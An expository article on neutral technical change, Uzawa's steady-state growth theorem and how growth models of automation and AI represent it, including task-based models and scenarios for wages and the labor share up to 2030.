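# Harrod-neutral and Hicks-neutral technical change in models of AI and economic growth

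## The three definitions of neutral technical change and Uzawa's theorem

Technical change is a change in how much output an economy can produce from the same capital and labor. Economists define three neutral kinds, named after Roy Harrod, Robert Solow and John Hicks. Harrod-neutral, or labor-augmenting, technical change has the same effect on output as adding workers. Solow-neutral, or capital-augmenting, technical change has the same effect as adding capital. Hicks-neutral technical change raises the output of every mix of inputs by the same percentage.

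The classification predates artificial intelligence, but every growth model that includes AI has to use it, because the form AI takes in the model largely determines its effects on growth, wages and workers' share of income. Three models of automation, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, differ in the form they give it. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that growth at constant rates requires technical progress that economists can write as labor-augmenting, and this result constrains all three models.

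### Factor shares and the elasticity of substitution

A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y that an economy gets from capital K and labor L. Growth models usually assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. If firms also pay each factor its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit), the payments to capital and labor add up to Y. The fraction of output that goes to the owners of capital is the capital share, and the rest is the labor share.

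When capital becomes more plentiful relative to labor, there are more units of capital but each earns less, so capital's share of income can rise or fall. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the capital-labor ratio firms use when the relative price of the two factors changes by one percent. If σ is below one, capital and labor are gross complements. Firms find it hard to replace one with the other, so the return on the more plentiful factor falls steeply and its share of income shrinks. If σ is above one, they are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful factor's share grows.

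A function in which σ is the same everywhere is a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α(A_K K)^ρ + (1 − α)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here α is a weight between zero and one, A_K and A_L are the levels of capital-augmenting and labor-augmenting technology, and ρ is negative when σ is below one. The products A_K K and A_L L are effective capital and effective labor. The shares depend only on the ratio between them:

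capital share / labor share = [α/(1 − α)] × (A_K K / A_L L)^ρ.

As σ approaches one, ρ approaches zero and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (A_K K)^α (A_L L)^(1−α), in which capital's share is α regardless of the quantities of capital and labor.

Economists still disagree about the size of σ. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) lists the main estimates. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey of many studies concluded that most of the evidence supports a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated a value above one in 2014, but five other papers from 2011 to 2015 found values below one. These estimates suggest that σ is more likely to be below one than above it.

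### What each definition holds fixed

A neutral invention leaves the factor shares unchanged. Because an invention also changes output and investment, a definition of neutrality must specify what to hold constant when comparing the shares. Hicks's definition compares them at the same ratio of capital to labor, Harrod's at the same ratio of capital to output, and Solow's at the same output per worker.

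| Type of change | Formula | Shares stay the same if this ratio does |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks-neutral | Y = A F(K, L) | K/L |
| Harrod-neutral | Y = F(K, A_L L) | K/Y |
| Solow-neutral | Y = F(A_K K, L) | Y/L |

With constant returns to scale, each formula keeps factor shares constant when the ratio in its definition is constant. In the Hicks case, A cancels out of the shares, so they depend only on K/L. In the Harrod case, Y/K = F(1, A_L L/K), so a constant K/Y means a constant ratio of capital to effective labor. In the Solow case, Y/L = F(A_K K/L, 1), so a constant Y/L means a constant ratio of effective capital to labor.

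*Harrod on the classification of technological progress* (Besomi, 1999) uses letters between Hicks and Harrod to show that they had different purposes. In 1932, Hicks was studying how inventions affect the division of income between capital and labor, and he counted an invention as neutral if it raised the marginal products of both in the same proportion. Harrod wanted to identify the inventions that would not disturb steady growth, and in 1948 he defined them as those that leave the capital-output ratio unchanged at a given rate of interest. In his example, from a 1937 letter, workers become twice as efficient, so that one man can mind ten machines instead of five. If the workers who build the machines also become twice as efficient, each machine costs half as much, and interest makes up the same share of the product's cost as before.

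Joan Robinson showed in 1938 that Harrod's kind of neutral invention amounts to "an all-round increase in the efficiency of labour". In 1961 Uzawa restated the definitions in terms of a production function and confirmed another of Robinson's results, that Hicks's and Harrod's definitions coincide only if the function is Cobb-Douglas. Hicks thought the search for an equivalence "a bit of a wild-goose chase". According to Theocharakis's Greek lecture notes on growth, *Σημειώσεις στην Οικονομική Μεγέθυνση* (2012), Solow's name became attached to the capital-augmenting form through a 1959 paper in which he modelled technical progress as embodied in successive generations of machines.

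For example, suppose capital's share is one third, so that capital earns half as much as labor, and K/L doubles. If technical change is Hicks-neutral, only the doubling of K/L affects the shares, and it multiplies the ratio of capital's share to labor's by 2^ρ. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls from a half to a quarter and capital's share falls to 20%. With σ = 1, capital's share does not change. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and capital's share rises to 41%. If technical change is instead purely Harrod-neutral and A_L doubles along with K/L, the ratio of capital to effective labor is unchanged, so capital's share stays at one third for every σ.

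That result depends on capital keeping up with A_L, and labor-augmenting progress can lower labor's share while investment lags. Suppose σ = 0.5 and A_L doubles while the capital stock stays fixed. Effective labor becomes more plentiful relative to capital, and labor's share falls from two thirds to one half. Wages still rise by 12.5%, because output per worker rises by half. Once K/L has also doubled, labor's share returns to two thirds and wages are double their original level.

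### The theorem and its proof

Grossman and colleagues recall the facts that made economists care about Harrod's version. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, while the ratio of capital to output has stayed almost constant. Factor shares were very stable from 1945 to about 2000. (Capital's share has risen since then, but when they wrote it was unclear whether the rise would last.) Economists model this pattern as a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate.

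Uzawa's own article is mostly about the equivalence of Harrod-neutral and labor-augmenting change, and Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, could find no clear statement and proof of the theorem in the literature. They supplied one that followed Uzawa's reasoning. Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, then found a proof of about a page, which Jones and Scrimgeour (2008), in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem*, adopted. It rests on these assumptions:

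- Output is Y_t = F(K_t, L_t; t), with constant returns to scale in K and L. The final t means that technology may change over time in any way whatever.
- Capital grows by the output that people do not consume, less depreciation at a constant rate δ: dK/dt = Y − C − δK, where C is consumption.
- The labor force grows at a constant rate n.
- Y, C and K each grow at a constant rate, and people invest some of their output.

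It follows that Y, C and K share a single growth rate, g, and that along the path

Y_t = F(K_t, A_L L_t; 0), with A_L growing at the rate g − n.

The production function at the starting date gives all later output if one multiplies only labor by a growing factor. Schlicht did not need to assume anything about why people save or how firms pay their workers.

The proof starts by dividing the capital accumulation equation by K, which shows that Y/K − C/K equals the growth rate of capital plus δ. This sum is constant. Y/K and C/K each have a constant growth rate, so their difference can stay constant forever only if both are constant or if they are equal. If they were equal, people would consume everything and invest nothing, which the assumptions exclude. Both ratios are therefore constant, so output, consumption and capital all grow at the rate g.

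The rest is constant returns to scale. At date 0, Y_0 = F(K_0, L_0; 0). Since then output and capital have grown by the factor e^(gt) and labor by e^(nt), so one can write the same equation with today's quantities:

Y_t e^(−gt) = F(K_t e^(−gt), L_t e^(−nt); 0).

Multiplying output and both inputs by e^(gt) gives

Y_t = F(K_t, e^((g−n)t) L_t; 0).

The factor on capital cancels because capital grew at the same rate as output, which leaves only the factor on labor, A_L. If output grows by 3% a year and the labor force by 1%, A_L grows by 2%, the same rate as output per worker.

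### Why capital and labor differ

The asymmetry between capital and labor comes from the accumulation equation, not the production function, as Groth (2015) explains in *Skill-biased technical change. Balanced growth theorems*. Capital is built from output that people do not consume, so on a balanced path it grows at the same rate as output. The labor force grows at a rate that, in these models, does not depend on output. Dividing the production function by Y gives 1 = F(K/Y, L/Y; t). Since K/Y is constant, L/Y must fall as technology improves to keep the right-hand side equal to one, so all of the progress appears as rising output per worker.

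Output grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of effective capital and effective labor, with the factor shares as weights. Unless the function is Cobb-Douglas, constant shares require effective capital and effective labor to grow at the same rate, which is then also the growth rate of output. K already grows at that rate, so A_K cannot grow. Hicks-neutral change is ruled out for the same reason. With constant returns, A F(K, L) = F(AK, AL), so it augments capital as much as labor. If A_K keeps rising anyway, factor shares may drift to extremes or growth may become explosive, as Schlicht (2015) notes.

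Cobb-Douglas is the exception because its exponents let one move a technology term from one factor to the other. In Y = (A_K K)^α (A_L L)^(1−α), the two terms combine into a single multiplier, A = A_K^α A_L^(1−α). With α at one third, growth of 3% a year in A_K has the same effect as 1% in A or 1.5% in A_L, and one could not tell them apart from data on output, capital and labor. Jones and Scrimgeour therefore see no real exception, since one can always rewrite Cobb-Douglas progress as labor-augmenting, which satisfies the theorem.

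This helps explain the popularity of the Cobb-Douglas function. Growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of capital, labor and technology, normally uses the Hicks-neutral form, and only Cobb-Douglas reconciles that form with balanced growth, as HET Website's *Technological Progress* points out. But the function is limiting for studying automation, because only a change in α can shift income from workers to owners, no matter how much capital or A_K increases.

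### What the theorem leaves open

Uzawa's theorem assumes balanced growth and derives the form technical progress must take, but it does not explain why inventions would take that form. Schlicht concluded from this that steady growth is a highly singular, and so highly improbable, case. He recalled that he and other theorists gave up on growth theory around 1970 because they did not want to build on such foundations. In later models, profit incentives steer inventors toward labor-augmenting technology, but Irmen (2016) argues in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem* that the purely labor-augmenting outcome of these models is mainly an artifact of the mathematics.

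Groth warns against reading "labor-augmenting" as a claim that the improvement originates with workers, through better skills or greater effort. A better machine can also appear in the aggregate as a rise in A_L. The fact that AI runs on computers, which are capital, therefore does not determine the form of its contribution to technical change.

Schlicht's proof gives a formula that matches the true technology's output along the path. The true technology may behave differently off the path, and even on the path the formula may not have the right marginal products, which economists use to calculate wages and returns. Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, observe that nearly all earlier work on the theorem matched only output, and they derive extra conditions under which the marginal products and σ also match.

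### The puzzle of cheaper machines

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. From 1947 to 2013, the price of US investment goods relative to consumption fell by an average of 2.0% a year, or about three quarters in total, and the price of equipment fell by 3.8% a year, or more than nine tenths in total, after adjustment for quality. Grossman and colleagues treat this decline as capital-augmenting progress, because a given amount of forgone consumption buys ever more effective capital. They extend the theorem to show that, with a fixed level of schooling, balanced growth with constant, positive factor shares requires either σ = 1 or no capital-augmenting progress, including progress from cheaper machines. But the United States seems to have had balanced growth, capital-augmenting progress and a σ below one at the same time.

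Their own solution is to model education separately from labor. Combining the two into a single quantity, human capital, as many models do, does not help because the theorem then applies to human capital just as it did to labor. With schooling separate, balanced growth becomes possible if additional capital raises the marginal product of schooling by proportionally more than it raises that of raw labor. When machines get cheaper and σ is below one, capital's share tends to fall. But the machines also make schooling more valuable, so people study longer, and a more educated workforce raises the demand for capital, which pushes the share back up.

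Let D be the labor each person supplies, which falls as schooling rises. The two forces cancel exactly only if the production function depends on D^a A_K K and D^(−b) A_L L, where a and b are positive constants. More schooling lowers D, so it augments labor and acts as if there were less capital. On the balanced path, D^a falls at the same rate that capital-augmenting progress raises A_K.

Grossman and colleagues concede that this is a knife-edge condition and prove that their model essentially requires it. In the version where people divide their lives between school and work, the share spent working must shrink at a constant percentage rate forever. Rising schooling fits the past century well enough, since average schooling rose steadily among Americans born between 1876 and 1982, but it is harder to accept as a permanent source of growth. Casey and Horii add that the result is a special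 case of Uzawa's two-factor theorem, since schooling depletes capital while technology augments it.

Casey and Horii instead question the assumption that there are only two factors. Land, energy and other natural resources receive roughly 8 to 9% of US income, and nobody can accumulate them by saving output. With such a factor in the model, balanced growth is compatible with capital-augmenting progress as long as capital has an elasticity of substitution of one with at least one other factor, which need not be labor.

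Suppose that capital and a fixed amount of land, X, form a Cobb-Douglas bundle, (A_K K)^0.8 X^0.2, and that the bundle and labor are gross complements. If output grows by 3% a year, the bundle has to grow by 3% as well. Capital also grows by 3%, but land does not grow, so without technical progress the bundle would grow by only 2.4%. Growth of 0.75% a year in A_K makes up the difference. Capital-augmenting progress, which was ruled out in the two-factor economy, here offsets the fixed supply of land, which saving cannot increase.

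Casey and Horii call the evidence on whether the condition holds inconclusive. Some studies suggest a long-run elasticity of about one between capital and energy. For land, Casey and Horii know only of studies of single sectors, which often put the elasticity between land and buildings close to one. They also calibrated a three-factor model to US data. The labor share in the model is constant as long as capital-augmenting progress stays on its trend, and it changes when that progress speeds up or slows down. Such deviations account for the movements of the US labor share from 1960 to 2000, but not for its fall since then.

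## How Acemoglu and Restrepo model automation as a transfer of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that economists should not represent automation as a rise in A_K or A_L. Larry Kotlikoff and Jeffrey Sachs, and separately William Nordhaus, had treated it as capital-augmenting change, in which better or cheaper machines replace workers to an extent that depends on σ. James Bessen had treated it as labor-augmenting. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that under automation machines take over tasks that people used to do, and that this can lower wages when a rise in A_K or A_L would raise them.

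### Wages and the labor share under factor augmentation

Suppose that the quantities of capital and labor are fixed and that firms pay workers their marginal product. Let s_K be capital's share of income. A 1% rise in either technology term then has these percentage effects:

| | 1% rise in A_K | 1% rise in A_L |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | s_K/σ | 1 − s_K/σ |
| Labor share | s_K(1/σ − 1) | −s_K(1/σ − 1) |

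With a capital share of 0.35 and σ = 0.7, a 1% rise in either A_K or A_L raises wages by 0.5%, but the labor share moves in opposite directions because the two changes raise output by different amounts. A 1% rise in A_K raises output by only 0.35%, so the labor share rises by 0.15%, or about a tenth of a percentage point. A 1% rise in A_L raises output by 0.65%, so the labor share falls by 0.15%. Hicks-neutral progress of 1% raises both A_K and A_L by 1%, so wages rise by 1% and the shares don't change.

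A rise in A_K can never lower wages in this setting, because with constant returns to scale more effective capital always makes an additional worker more valuable. A rise in A_L makes each worker more productive but also makes effective labor more plentiful, which lowers the pay per unit of effective labor. Wages fall only if σ is smaller than capital's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider values of σ that low unrealistic, although at σ = 0.4, the bottom of Chirinko's range, a 1% rise in A_L raises wages by only 0.125%.

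Acemoglu and Restrepo find these predictions hard to reconcile with their earlier study, in which industrial robots reduced local employment and wages. That evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since wages can fall in the places that adopt robots while workers elsewhere gain from cheaper goods.

### The task model

Their alternative starts from the separate tasks that go into production. It has four parts:

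1. Output requires a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. A CES function combines them, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.
2. Only labor can do the tasks above a threshold, β. Either factor can do the tasks below it, and within any one of those tasks capital and labor are perfect substitutes.
3. Labor's productivity relative to capital's rises with the number of the task, so people have a comparative advantage in the high-numbered tasks.
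4. Firms give each task to whichever factor does it more cheaply. Capital is plentiful enough, and so cheap enough relative to labor, that firms use it for every task up to β.

Automation is a rise in β, which represents a new technical capability. If labor were the cheaper way to do the tasks near the threshold, firms would not want to use this capability, and a rise in β would change nothing.

The formula is simplest when capital has the same productivity, A_K, in all its tasks and labor has the same productivity, A_L, in all of its own. Firms then spread capital evenly over a fraction β of the tasks and labor over the remaining 1 − β, which gives

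Y = [β^(1−ρ) (A_K K)^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) (A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is the ordinary CES function with weights that depend on β. The factor shares follow from it:

capital share / labor share = [β/(1 − β)]^(1−ρ) × (A_K K / A_L L)^ρ.

The exponent on β/(1 − β) is 1 − ρ, which equals 1/σ and is always positive. With K and L fixed, automation therefore lowers the labor share for any σ. Better machines and investment both act through the exponent ρ, which changes sign at σ = 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation does not correspond to any combination of changes in A_K and A_L, though Aghion, Jones and Jones rewrite a very similar formula using such a combination.

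When σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas with β in place of the exponent α, so automation raises capital's share one for one.

### When automation lowers wages

The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the labor share, but it also raises output, because firms adopt a machine only where it is cheaper than a worker. In the simplified version, the proportional change in the wage as β rises is

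d ln W/dβ = (1/σ) × [d ln Y/dβ − 1/(1 − β)].

The output term is the productivity effect. The term 1/(1 − β) is the displacement effect, the proportion of their tasks that workers lose. Wages fall if the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect.

In one example, Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.7, the midpoint of most estimates, and give capital and labor the same productivity in every task. They report that automation lowers wages when the capital-output ratio, K/Y, is between 2 and 6.5, and the US ratio is about 3. A lower limit of 2 implies that machines can do 40% of tasks, and with that share their formulas give an upper limit near 4.6, not 6.5. The US ratio is within both ranges.

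At a ratio of 3, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formulas imply that automating another 1% of all tasks raises output by 0.9% but takes away 1.7% of the tasks that workers still do. Wages fall by 1.1%, and the labor share falls from 66.4% to 65.1%.

The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore think "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt, are more likely to hurt workers than brilliant ones. In their example, this category is broad. At the US ratio, a machine does the newly automated task for 40% of a worker's cost, and wages still fall. Wages would rise only if the machine cost less than about a sixth as much as the worker.

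The results so far assume a fixed capital stock. Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages investment, and the additional capital raises wages. In the same example, if people invest until the return falls back to its original level, the capital stock grows by about 5% and wages end up 1.4% higher than before the automation, instead of 1.1% lower. The fall in wages is therefore temporary if saving responds strongly enough to the return. The labor share recovers only part of its loss and settles at 65.5%.

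### Better machines and new tasks

Machines can also improve at tasks they already do, which raises A_K but leaves β unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. It always raises wages, and it also raises the labor share if σ is below one. For example, when a company replaces its old inventory software with a better program, no worker loses a task. AI can therefore raise wages when it replaces older software, even though it can lower them when it takes over tasks from people.

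Technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as the technical work that followed from computer-assisted design. New tasks raise productivity, wages and the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting increase in labor demand the reinstatement effect, because it restores some of what labor lost to automation.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, warn against describing every technology that people work with as "augmenting". A better drill makes workers more productive only at drilling. If the demand for drilling is inelastic, firms need fewer hours of it, and the people who specialize in it can earn less. New tasks, by contrast, always raise the wages of the workers who get them.

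Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of these effects by comparing 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as education, age and gender, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours rose by 26%. Automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84% of the change in wage differences between groups, while their proxies for factor-augmenting technologies that favor skilled workers account for no more than a few percentage points. These comparisons support the distinction between automation and augmentation. However, they cannot show whether automation lowered wages overall, because a productivity gain that raises everyone's pay leaves the differences between groups unchanged.

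### How new tasks can balance automation

If β kept rising, the labor share would keep falling and growth would not be balanced. New tasks can prevent this. Suppose they enter at the top of the range while the oldest tasks, which machines do, drop out at the bottom. The range then runs from N − 1 to N, where N is the index of the newest task, and machines do the lowest fraction β of it. Automation raises β and new tasks lower it, so β stays constant if the two keep pace, even though machines keep taking over work that people used to do.

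This process can look exactly like labor-augmenting progress. Suppose capital is equally productive in every task, while labor's productivity in task i is e^(hi), where h is a positive constant. With β fixed, a rise in N multiplies labor's productivity by the same factor at every position in the range and leaves capital's unchanged. The production function is then the CES function with constant weights, a constant A_K and an A_L that grows in proportion to e^(hN). This is the form Uzawa's theorem requires, even though no single invention in the model raises workers' productivity in every task.

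Nothing in the mathematics makes automation and new tasks advance at the same speed. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, explain the balance through inventors' incentives. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labor, which makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for labor more profitable. If automation advances faster than new tasks, research shifts toward new tasks until the two advance at the same speed again.

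This mechanism has limits. If the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough relative to the wage, firms automate every task. In *The Race between man and machine*, a brief on the published version of the work, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) also caution that new tasks may not keep up with automation, which would make growth unbalanced and may work against labor's interests. The argument also assumes that people start out better than machines at each new task. An AI system that could learn new work as quickly as people do would undermine that assumption.

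Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used the framework to interpret past changes in US employment. Their estimates suggest that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017, according to the summary by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The first period fits balanced growth. In the second, β would have risen and lowered the labor share, which may explain the decline since 2000 that Casey and Horii's model could not account for.

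### Scenarios for AI up to 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the task framework in their scenarios and treat ordinary progress and AI separately. They published the scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Two of the five authors, Korinek and Charles Jones, also worked on the other two models of automation.

Ordinary progress is a stock of ideas that multiplies the productivity of labor in every task, so it corresponds to A_L. This stock grows by 1.67% a year and the labor force by 0.33%, which gives balanced growth of 2% a year without AI. Korinek and colleagues chose the labor-augmenting form because it makes this balanced path possible.

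In the model, AI changes individual tasks, and only in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work. Each scenario specifies what fraction of people's tasks AI performs and how much it raises productivity in them. A separate parameter, the automation share, sets how much of this use replaces workers rather than making them more productive. Another parameter sets how many new tasks for labor appear for each task automated. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

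AI lowers the cost of a task by the same amount whether it automates or augments the task. To a first approximation, the share of AI use that is automation therefore has no effect on total factor productivity (the output that the economy gets from a given mix of inputs), but it does affect who receives the gain. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of the tasks that people used to do, and three quarters of that use is automation. New tasks replace a quarter of the automated ones, so workers lose a net 6.75% of their tasks, and the labor share falls by about the same percentage. Because tasks are gross complements, spending then shifts toward the work that people still do, which adds back 2%. Capital becomes scarcer and more expensive, which subtracts 1.5%. In total, the labor share falls by about 6%, from 60% of income to roughly 56%.

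| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
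| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the additional output goes to owners of capital. Very little of the growth comes through A_L. AI speeds up research, but the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI.

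The average wage depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the main results, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental rate of capital, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1%, the average wage is 9.2% lower, and if capital is available without limit at the usual return, it is 30.1% higher. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, wages fall while capital is fixed and rise once it has adjusted. Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital responds fairly strongly to its rental rate because much of the capital that performs cognitive work is computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two.

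They also considered letting the stock of ideas augment both factors, and report that this has only small effects up to 2030 but would have larger ones over longer horizons. The effects grow because such progress would take the economy without AI off its balanced growth path, causing a drift in factor shares that is small over a few years but accumulates.

The model also leaves out productivity growth in the tasks that capital already performed before 2024, a related omission that may matter sooner. It does allow AI to keep improving at the tasks it newly automates. Productivity growth in already automated tasks, known as the deepening of automation, raises the labor share when tasks are gross complements. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it could be important for growth and for sustaining the labor share, so their scenarios may overstate how far the labor share would fall.

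## How Aghion, Jones and Jones find that automation augments labor and depletes capital

Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that no combination of changes in A_K and A_L can represent automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found such a combination in almost the same model. When tasks are gross complements, automation has the same effect on output as a rise in A_L together with a fall in A_K, so it augments labor and depletes capital. They call this surprising because one might expect automation to augment capital, since it increases the number of tasks that machines do.

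### The derivation

Aghion and colleagues use the same production function as Acemoglu and Restrepo's simplified version, but assume that one unit of capital or labor produces one unit of a task. Without any other technical change, output is

Y = [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Moving the β terms inside the powers of K and L gives two technology terms:

Y = [(A_K K)^ρ + (A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A_K = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and A_L = (1 − β)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

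Here A_K and A_L depend only on β, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula they measure how productive each factor is within its tasks. The exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ equals 1/(σ − 1), which is negative when σ is below one, so a rise in β then lowers A_K and raises A_L.

A_K falls because the same capital stock has to cover more tasks, leaving less for each. When tasks are gross complements, doing more kinds of task does not make up for doing less of each. The reverse holds for labor, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Automation raises output as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor, because firms are then replacing a scarce factor with a plentiful one.

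The signs reverse when σ exceeds one, because a wider range of tasks then more than makes up for the smaller amount of each. With σ = 2 the exponent is 1, so A_K = β and A_L = 1 − β. Automating another tenth of all tasks, from β = 0.5 to 0.6, raises A_K from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers A_L from 0.5 to 0.4.

### A worked example

Suppose that σ = 0.5, so the exponent is −2, and that there is one unit of labor. When β rises from 0.5 to 0.6, A_K falls from 4 to 2.78 and A_L rises from 4 to 6.25. The effect on wages depends on how much capital the economy has:

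| Capital | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 2.67 → 2.94 | 67% → 47% | 1.78 → 1.38 |
| K = 4 | 3.20 → 4.00 | 80% → 64% | 2.56 → 2.56 |
| K = 8 | 3.56 → 4.88 | 89% → 78% | 3.16 → 3.81 |

(The labor share here is (1 − β)^(1−ρ) (L/Y)^ρ. The 2017 version of the paper misprints the first term as β^(1−ρ).)

Output rises and the labor share falls in every row, but the wage falls by 22% when capital is scarce and rises by 20% when it is plentiful. Labor-augmenting automation therefore does not always raise wages. A rise in A_L of this size would raise the wage in all three rows if A_K stayed the same, but the accompanying fall in A_K pulls the wage down, especially where capital is scarce.

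With K = 4, the wage rises to a peak of 2.62 when β reaches about 0.55, then falls back to its starting level. The labor share is 72% at the peak.

### Autor and Kausik on the wage-maximizing labor share

Autor and Kausik's *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. With constant returns to scale, output per worker depends only on K/L and the technology in use. Among technologies that produce different labor shares, the share that maximizes the wage therefore depends only on K/L. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages.

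In the example above, the labor share that maximizes the wage is 79% with K = 2, 72% with K = 4 and 67% with K = 8. With K = 2, labor's share was 67%, already below the 79% that maximizes the wage, so more automation could only lower the wage. With K = 8, labor's share was still above the wage-maximizing level after automation.

Autor and Kausik fitted a CES function to US data from 1954 to 2019 and to data from eleven other industrialized countries, mostly from 1995 to 2021. They conclude that in all twelve countries the labor share is too high to maximize wages. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share, with K/L and total factor productivity unchanged, raises the average wage by 2.4%. By their calculation, the falling labor share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth over the period. In the other countries the labor share rose slightly, which reduced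 wage growth by about 6%.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States. With σ this close to one, their formula for the percentage wage gain from a 1% fall in the labor share is roughly the labor share times ln(K/L), minus one. They measure K/L in dollars of capital per hour of work. If they measured capital in thousands of dollars, ln(K/L) would be 6.9 lower and the estimated gain would become a loss. The task model fixes the unit by assuming that one unit of capital replaces one unit of labor, but nothing in the data shows that a dollar of capital replaces an hour of work.

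The estimates therefore do not refute Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, in which automation lowers wages at the US capital-output ratio if the capital stock is fixed. That example has the same weakness, because it simply assumes that capital and labor are equally productive in every task.

Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall if the labor share falls because firms gain market power. Even where the average wage rises, some workers may lose, and income becomes more unequal because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

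### The apparent conflict with Acemoglu and Restrepo

The two models imply the same effects of automation and differ only in how automation is described. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare automation with improvements, in which A_K or A_L rises and neither falls. In Aghion and colleagues' rewriting, one of them has to fall, A_K when σ is below one and A_L when σ is above one. A_K falls only because the same machines cover more tasks, and no machine becomes less productive at its task.

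The rewriting also fails at σ = 1, where the exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined. Automation then still raises capital's share, which changes in A_K and A_L cannot do in a Cobb-Douglas function. Acemoglu and Restrepo are therefore right that automation does not correspond to any factor-augmenting improvement, but for any other σ one can still write it in terms of A_K and A_L and apply Uzawa's theorem, as Aghion and colleagues correctly argue.

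### Automation and balanced growth

Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain why a long history of automation has not steadily raised growth or capital's share of income. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, σ is one and automation raises α, which is capital's share. If A grows at the rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), so automation should have raised growth as well as capital's share. With g at 1%, a rise in α from one third to one half would raise growth from 1.5% to 2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this prediction by adding new tasks for labor, and Aghion and colleagues do so by making tasks gross complements.

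When tasks are gross complements, automation raises capital's share of income, but capital accumulation lowers it. As capital becomes plentiful, automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller fraction of their income on them and more on the tasks that humans still do. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease, William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing part of the economy.

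In the first of three simulations, firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, and there is no other technical change. A_L then grows at the constant rate θ/(1 − σ), which is 2% a year in the simulation. A_K falls toward one as β approaches one, and levels off there. Technical change therefore becomes purely labor-augmenting in the long run, as Uzawa's theorem requires, and growth becomes steady.

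Capital's share starts at zero and levels off at around one third, even though the fraction of tasks that people do approaches zero. In the limit the share equals (K/Y)^ρ, which is one third when σ = 0.5 and the capital-output ratio is 3. This requires automation to be slow enough for investment to keep up. With σ = 0.5, investment of 21% of output and depreciation of 5%, capital's share would approach 100% if firms automated more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year.

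The first simulation leaves out improvements to existing machines, such as replacing the tractor with the combine harvester. If Hicks-neutral progress continues alongside automation, it keeps raising A_K as well as A_L, and growth is generally not balanced. In the second simulation, A grows by 2% a year and automation proceeds at the speed that keeps capital's share constant. The growth rate of output then equals the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of capital. As β rises, growth accelerates for as long as automation continues.

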